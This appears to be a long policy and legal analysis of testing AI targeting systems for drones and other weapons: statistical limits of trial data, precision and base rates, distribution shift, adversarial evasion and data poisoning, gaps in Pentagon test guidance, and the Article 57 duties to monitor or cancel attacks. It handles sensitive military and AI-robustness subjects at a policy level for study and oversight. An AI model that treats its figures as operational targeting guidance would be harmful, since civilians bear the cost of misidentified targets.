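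The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets US rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, and much of it concerns data. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on a second and measure it on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves so that developers don't unintentionally tune the model to the images testers will use to judge it. This fourth set must include examples unlike the training data.

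Under the manual, operational testers also have to assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. An operational test can therefore cover human supervision as well as software. But the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system, such as laboratory scores, may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

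Passing a test shows only that this version of the system probably fails less often than a stated rate when similar people use it in similar conditions. A test with more trials can support a lower rate.

### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose testers show a recogniser 300 scenes and it makes no serious mistakes. A system with a small failure rate could get through all 300 by luck. If its true chance of failing in any one scene is p, and the scenes are independent, the chance of no failures in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ.

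After n tests without a failure, testers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate p. By convention, they use the value of p that would give a 5 per cent chance of no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, a clean run of 300 would happen no more than about one time in 20. This does not mean the system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

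Claims of lower failure rates require many more trials. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support "below one in 1,000" and 300,000 to support "below one in 100,000". A single failure among the 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The testers would then need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit back to 1 per cent.

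Suppose the fault that makes the drones misread local clothing causes one wrongful attack in every 200 missions. Testers who ran 300 independent missions would have about a 22 per cent chance of missing it, even if the missions included the right clothing and camera angles in realistic proportions. They would always miss it if they never tried the angle that triggers the error.

Independence is harder to achieve than it sounds. Three hundred video frames from ten drives past the same parked trucks are much closer to ten trials than to 300, because whatever helps the model in one frame probably helps it in the next. If each drive counts as one trial, the upper limit is about 26 per cent. (The shortcut 3/n is too rough for numbers this small.)

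The bound also holds only if the testers drew their trials from the conditions in which soldiers will use the system, in roughly the same proportions. If the trials covered only 95 per cent of those conditions, then in the worst case the system always fails in the other 5 per cent, and the limit on its overall failure rate is about 6 per cent. Another 10,000 trials without a failure in the same conditions would lower that limit only to about 5 per cent.

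The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models can react strongly to small changes in input and their outputs depend in complex ways on the training data. Developers also change these systems quickly, which makes it harder to generalise from any particular test. Completing 300 trials without a failure is evidence in favour of the version tested, but a retrained model may need new trials.

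### Why an accurate recogniser may still choose the wrong targets

Even a thorough test can mislead someone who relies on the wrong figure. Suppose a recogniser finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles it scans and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones as military, and that these rates are the same everywhere. An army tests it on 10,000 vehicles, half of them military, then uses it in two places where most of the traffic is civilian.

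| | Test set | Near the front | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles among 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Military vehicles correctly flagged | 4,750 | 95 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 50 | 99 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 49% | 16% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Near the front, about half the flags are correct. In the quiet district only about 16 per cent are, so a force that attacked every flagged vehicle there would hit about five civilian vehicles for each military one. The model is the same in both places, but the quiet district has fewer military vehicles and about as many civilian vehicles that the model could mistake for them.

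The last row shows why "accuracy" is a poor summary. It is higher in the quiet district than in the test, although a much larger share of the flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate in the quiet district, because almost every vehicle there is civilian. The Pentagon manual therefore also calls for measures of recall and precision. Recall is the share of real military vehicles that the model finds, here 95 per cent. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, matters most to the drivers of flagged vehicles.

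Engineers can improve precision by raising the recogniser's threshold for flagging a vehicle, but it will then miss more military vehicles. If a stricter setting found only 80 per cent of military vehicles but wrongly flagged just one civilian vehicle in 1,000, about 62 per cent of its flags in the quiet district would be correct. An engineer who picks the threshold is partly deciding how to balance risk to soldiers against risk to civilians.

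Even perfect precision in testing wouldn't show that a model can distinguish lawful targets from protected people and objects, as the law requires, because testers score it against labels that simplify the law. If the label is "military vehicle", for example, flagging an army ambulance would count as correct, although the law generally protects army ambulances.

If a person checks a flag before anyone attacks, the flag is also only a proposal. But the check needs to be thorough, because in the table's quiet district, an analyst who approved flags without looking further would be wrong five times out of six.

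### Unfamiliar places, enemies and unexplained errors

The vehicle example makes the recogniser look better by assuming that its error rates stay fixed. Under distribution shift, they change too. If tractors at dusk raised the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 1 to 3 per cent, only about 6 per cent of the flags in the quiet district would be correct. Testers who knew what traffic to expect could have predicted the fall from 99 to 16 per cent, but they would have needed images of tractors to predict the further fall to 6 per cent.

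*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler version of the problem, in which repeated testing in one place can make a weapon perform worse elsewhere. Engineers might train a weapon on images from many climates but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe, adjusting it each time it makes a mistake there. After enough adjustments, it may work very well in Europe but worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. On this account, varied training data is no substitute for testing in varied places.

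The paper argues for regulation and presents such cases as scenarios rather than measurements. The mechanism is familiar in machine learning, but testers have to measure how large the effect is for a particular weapon.

The 3/n calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which a system fails and creates them on purpose, as the army in the lawyers' hypothetical case did by putting tyres on its tanks. If a condition that causes failure occurs in one natural scene in 10,000, it will almost certainly not show up in 300 trials, but an enemy that discovers it may reproduce it on every tank.

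A plywood decoy in an empty field only wastes ammunition, but other deceptions shift the danger to civilians. If soldiers disguise their trucks as farm vehicles, the attacking force may set its recogniser to flag targets more readily, which will also make it flag more real farm vehicles. The Pentagon manual requires testers to attack the AI itself, using techniques that include evasion (manipulating the system's inputs) and data poisoning (tampering with the data used to build or test it). These trials are valuable, but they cover only the tricks that the testers think of.

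The opacity of learned models compounds these problems by limiting what testers can conclude about cases they haven't tried. Engineers who understand why a missile's fuel burns more slowly in the cold can fire it at a few temperatures and calculate the rest. But according to the department's guidebook, a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. Suppose the tanks in most of the training pictures stood on churned mud. The model may have learned to recognise tanks, mud, or some mixture of the two, and it will pass any test in which they appear together. To find out which it learned, the engineers have to test it on each without the other, with a tank on clean tarmac and a tractor on mud.

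That test is easy to run once someone has thought of it. Engineers can also use tools that highlight which parts of an image influenced the result. For some properties, they can use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a program can do. The guidebook recommends these as a complement to physical testing. A proof that a drone can't leave its assigned area could be very useful. It is much harder to prove that a drone can't mistake a tractor for a truck, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what a tractor looks like.

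### Language models and the people who use them

Tests of vehicle recognisers at least resemble the job, since the model processes pictures in both. Developers often test language models, by contrast, on thousands of fixed questions with known answers. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out that popular benchmarks of this type measure performance on static questions, whereas military decisions are live and uncertain. A model may therefore do very well on the benchmarks and less well in a command post.

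Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, take the criticism further in *Testing the Limits*. They argue that testing should cover the whole arrangement: the model, its data and screens, the people using it, the chain of command and the speed at which they all work. They add that the safety tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is fit to sell don't cover international law or support for military decisions.

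The number of wrongful attacks depends on how well officers check a model's assessments as well as on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model assesses 100 possible targets and is right about 90. Officers with an hour to check each target might catch eight of the ten mistakes, leaving two. With 20 seconds, which is how long some Israeli soldiers reportedly had to validate a target in Gaza, they might catch one, leaving nine. These catch rates are invented, but they illustrate how wrongful attacks can more than quadruple while the model's score stays at 90 per cent.

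Users also change what the model does, as the officers in Kwik's chat-program case did with their urgent questions, but a benchmark gives every model the same neutral questions. Shoker and Dorsey say developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to the output instead of examining it. A benchmark without users can't measure this effect.

The Pentagon has begun to look at users, though not always in a way that addresses this concern. According to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), officials started tests in March 2026 to see which models 25 of the department's "power users" favoured. Users' preferences are useful to know when buying software, but people may favour a model because it is quick and agreeable, and these qualities could make its mistakes harder to notice.

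A plan by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, comes much closer to what Shoker and Dorsey want. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the unit was looking for a standard testing tool that would work with any contractor's AI. The tool would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and would simulate stress and failing networks. If the team did no better than the AI alone, the army would learn that its human check was adding nothing. The unit was still looking for such a tool in March, which suggests that the department didn't yet have a standard one when the air campaign against Iran began.

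Even a test with real users can measure the wrong thing. A Pentagon centre for civilian protection claimed that two tools it had developed, a map layer for Maven and an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time isn't the same as being accurate. If a task that took 100 minutes now takes three, staff could use the 97 minutes saved to check more thoroughly, or process about thirty times as many targets. The exercise doesn't show which they would do in a war.

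### The state of US testing

The Pentagon's official testing guidance has a large gap on generative AI, the category that includes language models. Its operational-test manual, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. The manual expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The developmental guidebook also leaves generative AI for later editions. US forces have reportedly used a language model to prioritise targets in Iran, so the department may have used such a tool in combat before deciding how to test one.

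For the systems it does cover, the manual sets demanding test requirements that continue after a system enters service. Program managers must set criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must make it possible to detect promptly when a system's input data have drifted from what it was built for, and they must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. These requirements don't put a person in charge of watching each attack. But an army that followed the manual couldn't use its tests to justify ending its monitoring of the system, because the monitoring is part of the test programme. The Department of Defense (2025) has also issued a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems.

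Program offices then have to turn such guidance into plans. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how well the rules help them do this. Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programs through the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. One is a targeting tool that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. The other is an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

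For the targeting tool, only testing earned "explicit", and only because Lugo and Davis counted supplementary advice from the Pentagon's AI office. A team that followed the core rules alone might test the tool as if it were ordinary software. The other four subjects came out as "partial":

- **Data:** no rule says how good the labels must be or how to record where training data came from.
- **Traceability:** nobody has to link each release to the exact data and model behind it, so investigators might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software flaw or from poisoned data.
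- **Upkeep:** there are no standard triggers for retraining a model or approving it again when its performance declines.
- **Human oversight:** the pathway requires no oversight plan and has no review at which officials must confirm that operators can override the tool.

The same rules were generally good enough for the flight planner. This comparison is the most useful part of the study because it suggests that the gaps come from features of AI, not just from loosely written rules.

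The ratings are one person's judgements about an imaginary program, and they cover planning rather than what happens in service. Lugo and Davis's list of governing documents also omits the 2024 operational-test manual, which requires a monitoring plan and criteria for testing again. Including it might have led to a more positive assessment of upkeep, but the central complaint would remain, because the manual lets each program choose its own criteria and sets no threshold at which declining performance must lead to action.

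Applying rules also takes staff. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' operational tests. His reason, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons. His memo allowed the office 30 civilian and 15 military posts.

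Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, while CBS News put the number of civilians at 118. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, probably gives the best figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which counts authorised civilian posts. These fell by two-thirds, from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, restoring about a quarter of the lost posts. Vacancies could explain the gap between GAO's 89 and the official's 82, but the CBS figure is harder to explain.

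The office also oversees fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. But the number of programs per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to nearly six just after them, and was almost four in January 2026. This is a rough measure of workload, because some of the posts are administrative.

Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach soldiers with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), however, says the office continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing.

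GAO's findings concern weapons in general, and a smaller office could in principle do better work on AI if it hired the right specialists. But an official covering an unfamiliar type of weapon is less likely to notice when 300 trials provide only as much evidence as ten, or when a test set contains far more tanks than the battlefield will.

The wider incentives favour speed. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War ordered officials to measure how fast its leading AI projects field new tools, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and effect. A targeting tool whose users accept every proposal would score very well on usage. Its score on "mission impact" would depend on whether anyone counted the targets it got wrong.

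### What a test can do that a monitor can't

Despite these limits on testing, a person watching an attack would not necessarily do better than a tester, and in some respects she would do much worse. A person who supervises 200 missions has only about a 2 per cent chance of meeting a situation that arises once in 10,000 missions. Testers can stage that situation 300 times in a simulator, from different angles and in different light, without putting anyone in danger. The Pentagon manual calls for simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions", and one of the leading projects in the 2026 strategy is meant to speed up simulation.

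A human supervisor usually learns about a fault when it happens, with perhaps two seconds to act. Testers can find the fault months earlier and have the developer remove it from every unit at once. They can also measure how well supervisors perform by secretly inserting errors into an exercise and counting how many the supervisors catch. An army that assigned supervisors without testing them this way would be assuming that they catch errors, much as it might assume that untested software works.

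A simulation can also fail to resemble the place where the system will be used. If the simulated village omits the local clothing, no number of runs will reveal that the clothing confuses the drone. The manual requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its surroundings, but they can compare it only with places they know about. Simulation therefore works best for dangers that people can foresee, such as an ambulance in a convoy or a child running into the road.

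Tests also help decide where a system may operate. Suppose a commander will use the recogniser only where at least 95 per cent of its flags are correct. Among 600 vehicles, 100 of them military, it would flag 95 military vehicles and five civilian ones, which just meets that limit. She can therefore use it where at least one vehicle in six is military, if the tested error rates hold there. In the quiet district, where one vehicle in 500 is military, she should find another method or have someone confirm each target independently. No treaty establishes that 95 per cent is enough, but a limit like this gives her something definite to check.

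Defenders of early oversight can fairly say that testing should work this way, but someone still has to know what traffic is on the road that day. If the armoured column drives away while the drone is in flight, leaving no military vehicles on the road, every vehicle the recogniser then flags as military is a false positive.

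## What the law requires of people while an attack is under way

If the column drives off while the drone is still in the air, leaving only farm traffic on the road, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I determines whether anyone has to notice the change and stop the drone. Most of the article covers what people must do before they attack. One short clause covers attacks that turn out to be unlawful once they have started, and lawyers disagree about how hard anyone has to look for signs that an attack is unlawful.

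### Whom each clause addresses

The article opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. The clause doesn't specify who has this duty, so it applies to everyone involved. It also covers more than attacks, since lawyers writing a 1987 commentary for the ICRC took "military operations" to include any movements and manoeuvres that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. A drone that is still searching is already part of such an operation, even if it has struck nothing.

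The next duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and tactics. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This assessment has to allow for malfunctions. In the 1991 Gulf War, the British air commander twice vetoed targets because a malfunctioning weapon could have caused severe damage nearby. A commander who knows that a recogniser wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles has a similar risk to weigh, and can use that error rate to do so.

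The delegates who negotiated the Protocol argued about who counts as planning or deciding upon an attack. Switzerland complained that the words might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and several other delegations raised similar concerns. But most delegations wanted a single rule that would also cover close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide alone. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, concludes that the duties reach every level of command, and he extends responsibility to people who develop, review and approve weapons. That extension is doubtful, because an engineer who trained a classifier two years before an attack did not plan or decide upon it.

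Jensen borrows a case from Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, to show how widely armies already divide these decisions. A targeting team that includes a lawyer approves a target, and a fighter pilot flies out to bomb it. She can't see the target properly in the poor weather, so she relies on her briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The last person in the chain therefore doesn't always have to verify the target herself, but somebody in the chain must have done it.

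The clause on cancelling or suspending an attack also doesn't specify who must act. The ICRC's commentators thought it applied primarily to those who carry out the attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. Switzerland entered a reservation limiting all the duties in this part of the article to commanders at battalion level or above, but later withdrew it.

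Two further clauses require attackers to give advance warning where circumstances permit and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. A drone that picks one of three radars is making that choice, so its commander would have to include this rule in the drone's instructions.

### States outside the Protocol

In a 2005 study, the ICRC identified matching rules in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The table lists the treaty's main clauses beside these rules.

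| Article 57 | Whom it addresses | What it requires | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Nobody by name | Constant care in military operations | Rule 15 |
| Paragraph 2(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide | Everything feasible to verify the target | Rule 16 |
| Paragraph 2(a)(ii) | Those who plan or decide | All feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics | Rule 17 |
| Paragraph 2(a)(iii) | Those who plan or decide | No attack if they expect excessive civilian harm | Rule 18, on assessing that harm |
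| Paragraph 2(b) | Nobody by name | Cancellation or suspension once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful | Rule 19 |

Rule 15 doesn't specify who must comply, and neither does the treaty paragraph it matches. The other four rules place duties on "each party to the conflict", whereas the treaty places them on planners, except in the cancellation clause, which doesn't specify who must act. Rule 19 is also less strict than that clause, because it requires a party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, and the clause doesn't mention feasibility.

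The US government criticised the study's methods in 2006, so it may not accept each rule as the ICRC worded it. But the US Air Force had printed the Protocol's wording on verification and cancellation in a 1976 pamphlet, before states adopted the treaty. In its Law of War Manual, the Defense Department requires feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks, and counts cancelling an attack because of new information as one of them. Since 2023 it has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

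The manual states that people who use weapons that select targets autonomously may be obliged to take more precautions as the autonomous functions become more sophisticated. Its two examples are monitoring the weapon's operation and fitting a mechanism that deactivates it after a certain time. The manual presents these only as possibilities, so a commander could argue that a timer is enough. Even so, the leading military power outside the Protocol accepts in its own guidance that feasible precautions may include monitoring the weapon.

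### Does a duty to cancel imply a duty to watch?

On a narrow reading, the cancellation clause binds only people who learn that something is wrong. The negotiating record gives this reading some support. Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive". It was told that "apparent" meant the same as "evident", and later said it understood the word to mean becoming aware or realising.

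The structure of Article 57 supports the same reading. The duty to verify already deals with carelessness, and it requires only what is feasible. The treaty's cancellation clause has no such limit, so if it required people to watch their targets, it would require this even of a gun crew firing at night over a hill. A rule without that limit makes more sense if it only forbids people to continue an attack they know to be unlawful.

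Supporters of a wider reading start from the duty of constant care. In the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, a group of experts that included Jensen took "constant" to mean that the duty continues throughout an operation. They wrote that it requires "situational awareness at all times", including after preparations end. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, similarly advises that the parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The ICRC's commentators concluded that an attacker with no direct view of a distant target needs to be even more cautious.

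None of this quite establishes a duty to monitor an attack under way. Diakonia's advice mostly concerns checks before each attack, and caution could mean choosing a different weapon rather than monitoring the attack. The Tallinn experts were writing in their personal capacities and about cyber operations. They also wrote that people who neither planned nor decided on an attack must act if information "come[s] to their attention", which is closer to the narrow reading.

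Jensen accepts that care must be constant, but thinks a machine could exercise it. In his view, every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from its own sensors or from outside, and reviewers should test this ability before the weapon is fielded. Lewis (2022), in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*, starts from the premise that international law presupposes human agents to carry out its duties, and concludes that people must be able to understand and assess any use of AI in an armed conflict. On that premise, a fact recorded only in a drone's memory has not become apparent to anyone who owes a legal duty.

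The disagreement matters little if the drone recognises an ambulance and breaks off the attack, since the ambulance is safe either way. It matters more if the drone's sensors pick up something its engineers didn't anticipate, such as a family in a rowing boat. Even if the drone records a clear picture of them, the attack will go ahead unless its software treats that picture as a reason to stop or a person sees it.

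Information can also reach someone who can't act on it. Suppose an observer sees soldiers leave a civilian bus twenty minutes before a drone is due to strike it. The observer knows that the bus is no longer a lawful target but can't stop the drone, and the operator, who could stop it, doesn't know. Under Britain's interpretation of the treaty clause, neither of them has broken it. The customary rule is more demanding here because it applies to the party as a whole, and a party that does everything feasible to cancel unlawful attacks would presumably give the observer a way to reach the operator.

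The Tallinn experts describe a similar arrangement in one of their examples. An operator monitors a computer network while the attackers await authorisation, and must report any material change to the commander as soon as possible. The example ends before the attack is launched, so it shows how information should reach the commander but not how long somebody must keep collecting it.

### A weapon that nobody can observe

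On the narrow reading, a commander who chooses a drone that sends no data back can never breach the cancellation clause, because nothing can become apparent to her after launch. If Article 57 contained no other duties, an army could reduce its legal obligations by buying weapons without cameras or radios.

Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that the commander still had other duties, including the duty to take feasible precautions when she chose the drone. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, says the measures needed at the planning stage may include limits on time, area and payload, and communication links that let a person override the weapon when necessary. If a drone with a working link was available and would have reduced the risk to civilians without losing any military advantage, the commander breached the law when she picked the other one,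 whether or not the bus later emptied.

If a commander has no better weapon than a drone that can't report back, she must verify the target well enough before launch that her information will still be good at impact. If she can't, she may have to give up the attack. The British military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers wrote that aircrew who could not safely fly low enough to identify a target should not attack if there was a real danger to civilians and no friendly forces were in immediate danger. The same reasoning applies to the commander, although she risks losing the target instead of a crew.

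The readings differ more sharply when a drone sends back good video but nobody sees the family land beside the radar because the operator is busy with another task. On the narrow reading, the danger never became apparent, so nobody breached the cancellation clause. On the wide reading, the army ignored information it could have had by looking at a screen. A commander who turned the screen off in order not to know would have a weak defence on either reading, since many legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but ordinary inattention is harder to classify.

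Article 57 as a whole seems to often require someone to watch an attack, though its cancellation clause alone probably doesn't. An army isn't taking constant care if it leaves a video feed unwatched when watching could protect civilians and the operator has nothing more urgent to do. This duty applies only where watching is feasible and would help, so it doesn't prohibit every weapon without a link to an operator, just as the law doesn't prohibit missiles that nobody can recall. The duty is an inference from several clauses, and no international court appears to have tested it on an autonomous weapon.

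### Whether better technology raises what an army owes

Under the 1996 protocol on landmines, which Human Rights Watch cites, what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including humanitarian as well as military considerations.

Attackers must do everything feasible, so their duty grows with their capabilities. Shoker and Dorsey therefore argue that others may hold an advanced military to a higher standard because it can take more precautions. An army with a surveillance drone over a village may have to use it to check a house, which a militia with only a map would not be required to do.

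The better-equipped side also gains a military advantage from its equipment, which makes this less unfair than it may seem. But the argument has limits. A brigade's only surveillance drone may be busy protecting a convoy, and another one in a warehouse doesn't help the officer who has to decide now.

Removing the crew from an aircraft also makes it harder to justify not taking a closer look at a target. In 1999, NATO pilots over Kosovo flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and some bombed refugees they had mistaken for a military convoy. A committee that later reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found that flying lower would have improved the chance of avoiding the mistake. The pilots could answer that flying lower risked their lives. An army that sends a drone down for a second look risks only the drone, so it needs some other reason if it doesn't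 do so.

Experience also changes what is feasible. Human Rights Watch reported that, during the same campaign, a midday attack on a bridge in the Serbian town of Varvarin killed civilians, and that pilots were then ordered not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the organisation criticised US forces for continuing to use satellite-phone signals to locate and attack Iraqi leaders, although the method kept failing and killing civilians. It argued that persisting with it could itself be a failure to take all feasible precautions.

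In 2004, a claims commission set up after the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia applied a similar standard. Eritrean aircraft had missed their intended targets and hit civilians, and the commission held Eritrea responsible partly because it had failed to take appropriate action to prevent a recurrence. This reasoning can apply even if the earlier accident was lawful. In Kwik's case of the drones that misread local clothing, the first deaths may have been nobody's fault, but the army would have had to respond to them. The commission's decision gives some legal support to system-level monitoring. It gives weaker support to a duty to look for undiscovered faults, because Eritrea's error, bombing the wrong neighbourhood, was obvious.

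### Time pressure of the army's own making

Suppose twelve analysts each need half an hour to check a building, so together they can check 24 an hour. The army introduces software that proposes 240 an hour. If the army attacks all of them at that rate, each analyst has three minutes per building. The army's lawyer could say that spending more time on each building was no longer feasible.

Under the rule that Human Rights Watch proposes, an army couldn't plead a lack of time that it created itself, so this excuse would fail. No treaty article states the rule explicitly, but it fits the duty to take precautions in choosing methods of attack. The army chose to pursue 240 buildings with twelve analysts. It could have hired more analysts or attacked only the 24 buildings that the analysts had checked properly, and the law didn't require it to strike the others.

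One reasonable counter-argument is that "military considerations" include speed. An army may lose a battle if it waits for perfect information, and an enemy that uses AI to attack faster leaves everyone less time. But this justifies haste only for particular targets. There may be no time for a second check on a rocket launcher that will fire in two minutes, but there is time to check a barracks that will still be there for days, even if both are on the same list.

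A commander who pleads lack of time should therefore be able to say what she would have lost by waiting to strike this target. If she would only have hit fewer targets that day, the pressure came from her own side. The test is harder to apply to a large campaign, because hitting many ordinary targets at once may paralyse the enemy when hitting them slowly would not. That is a real military advantage, but the army would still have to plan for it by checking the targets before the campaign began.

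### When an attack begins and ends

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but doesn't specify when one begins or ends. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but it can matter for a weapon that searches for hours. Jensen cites the Harpy NG, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. If civilian vehicles that a weapon would misidentify arrive on a road once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a nine-hour search is about 59 per cent.

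The whole search might count as a single attack, from activation until the drone strikes or stops searching. This makes it easy to identify the person who decided on the attack, and it means that the duty to cancel lasts all nine hours. But if a weapon can strike several times, treating its whole flight as one attack could distort the assessment of proportionality. Suppose a commander expects it to destroy five radars, four of them in empty fields and the fifth beside a crowded clinic. The expected deaths at the clinic may not look excessive if she weighs them against the value of all five radars, but they may if she weighs them against the value of the fifth alone. The Protocol forbids bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one, which suggests that she shouldn't combine the radars.

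Alternatively, each strike could count as a separate attack that begins when the drone selects a target. This avoids the problem with the clinic, but no person plans or decides upon anything at that moment. The duties of planners would then apply to no one, unless they applied to whoever activated the drone.

A lawyer might also treat the duty to cancel an attack as ending at launch. Jensen writes that the person conducting an attack must keep applying the law until the attack "is actually launched", and quotes a comparison with throwing a rock. That limit makes sense for weapons that nobody can call back, but it would be odd for a drone that its operator can still stop eight hours after launch. Jensen avoids this result by requiring autonomous weapons to be capable of stopping.

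The better parts of these approaches can be combined. The commander who activates the weapon decides on every strike it may make and must judge the expected harm of each separately. The duty of constant care covers the time in between because it applies to operations as well as attacks. A longer search therefore means she must verify more and take care for longer. If she can't manage that for nine hours, she can set the drone to land after one hour.

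### Mines, and what their rules do and don't show

The states that negotiated the Protocol faced a similar problem with mines. Their general view was that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person, even if the soldier who laid it left years earlier. Mines are also the only class of weapon for which treaties expressly address surveillance after the weapon is in place.

Under the 1907 Hague Convention VIII, a free-floating contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored one as soon as it breaks loose. States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines "cease to be under surveillance", the state must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The convention thus presupposes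 that somebody is watching the mines, but it doesn't prohibit a navy from leaving them.

The 1996 landmine rules (Amended Protocol II) are stricter. If anti-personnel mines lack approved mechanisms for destroying and deactivating themselves, the army must put them in a marked area, fence it or protect it by other means, and have military personnel monitor it to keep civilians out. The army doesn't have to monitor mines that meet the technical standard, which requires at least 90 per cent to destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but all three have accepted these rules.

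The landmine rules also allow an army to stop monitoring if enemy action forces it out of the mined area, but it must resume if it regains control. The closest equivalent for a drone is enemy jamming of its radio link. By analogy, jamming would excuse an army for not monitoring its drones, but having bought drones without a radio would not.

The comparison with mines gives some support to both sides. States have imposed duties that continue after soldiers put a weapon in place, so such a duty isn't inherently unreasonable. But states have also accepted a time limit as a substitute for monitoring, which supports the case for using a drone unobserved for twenty minutes. The special rules for mines may also suggest that the general rules don't already require surveillance, though not conclusively, because treaties often spell out what a general duty requires in a difficult case. The landmine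 protocol lists monitoring among the measures to consider when deciding which precautions are feasible.

The physical differences between mines and drones matter more. A minefield stays where it is, so guards can protect civilians by keeping them out, without knowing the condition of each mine. Nobody can fence off the area beneath a drone that searches 50 square kilometres of enemy territory. But a drone may have some ability to tell a soldier from a farmer, which most mines lack, and it doesn't stay dangerous for decades unless it fails to explode. The comparison works best for a weapon that waits in one place, such as an armed sensor guarding a road.

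Most states later banned anti-personnel mines anyway. The ICRC (2026) argues that some of the most effective bans came before armies had used a weapon widely, as with blinding lasers. Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that states banned anti-personnel mines because of their indiscriminate effects, which a well-tested weapon aimed at radars may not have.

### What commanders must prevent

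Commanders have duties beyond the attacks they order. Article 87 of the Protocol requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by the forces under their control and, where necessary, suppress and report them. Commanders must also ensure that their subordinates know their own legal obligations. A commander neglects this duty by giving operators a stop button without ever explaining when the law requires them to press it.

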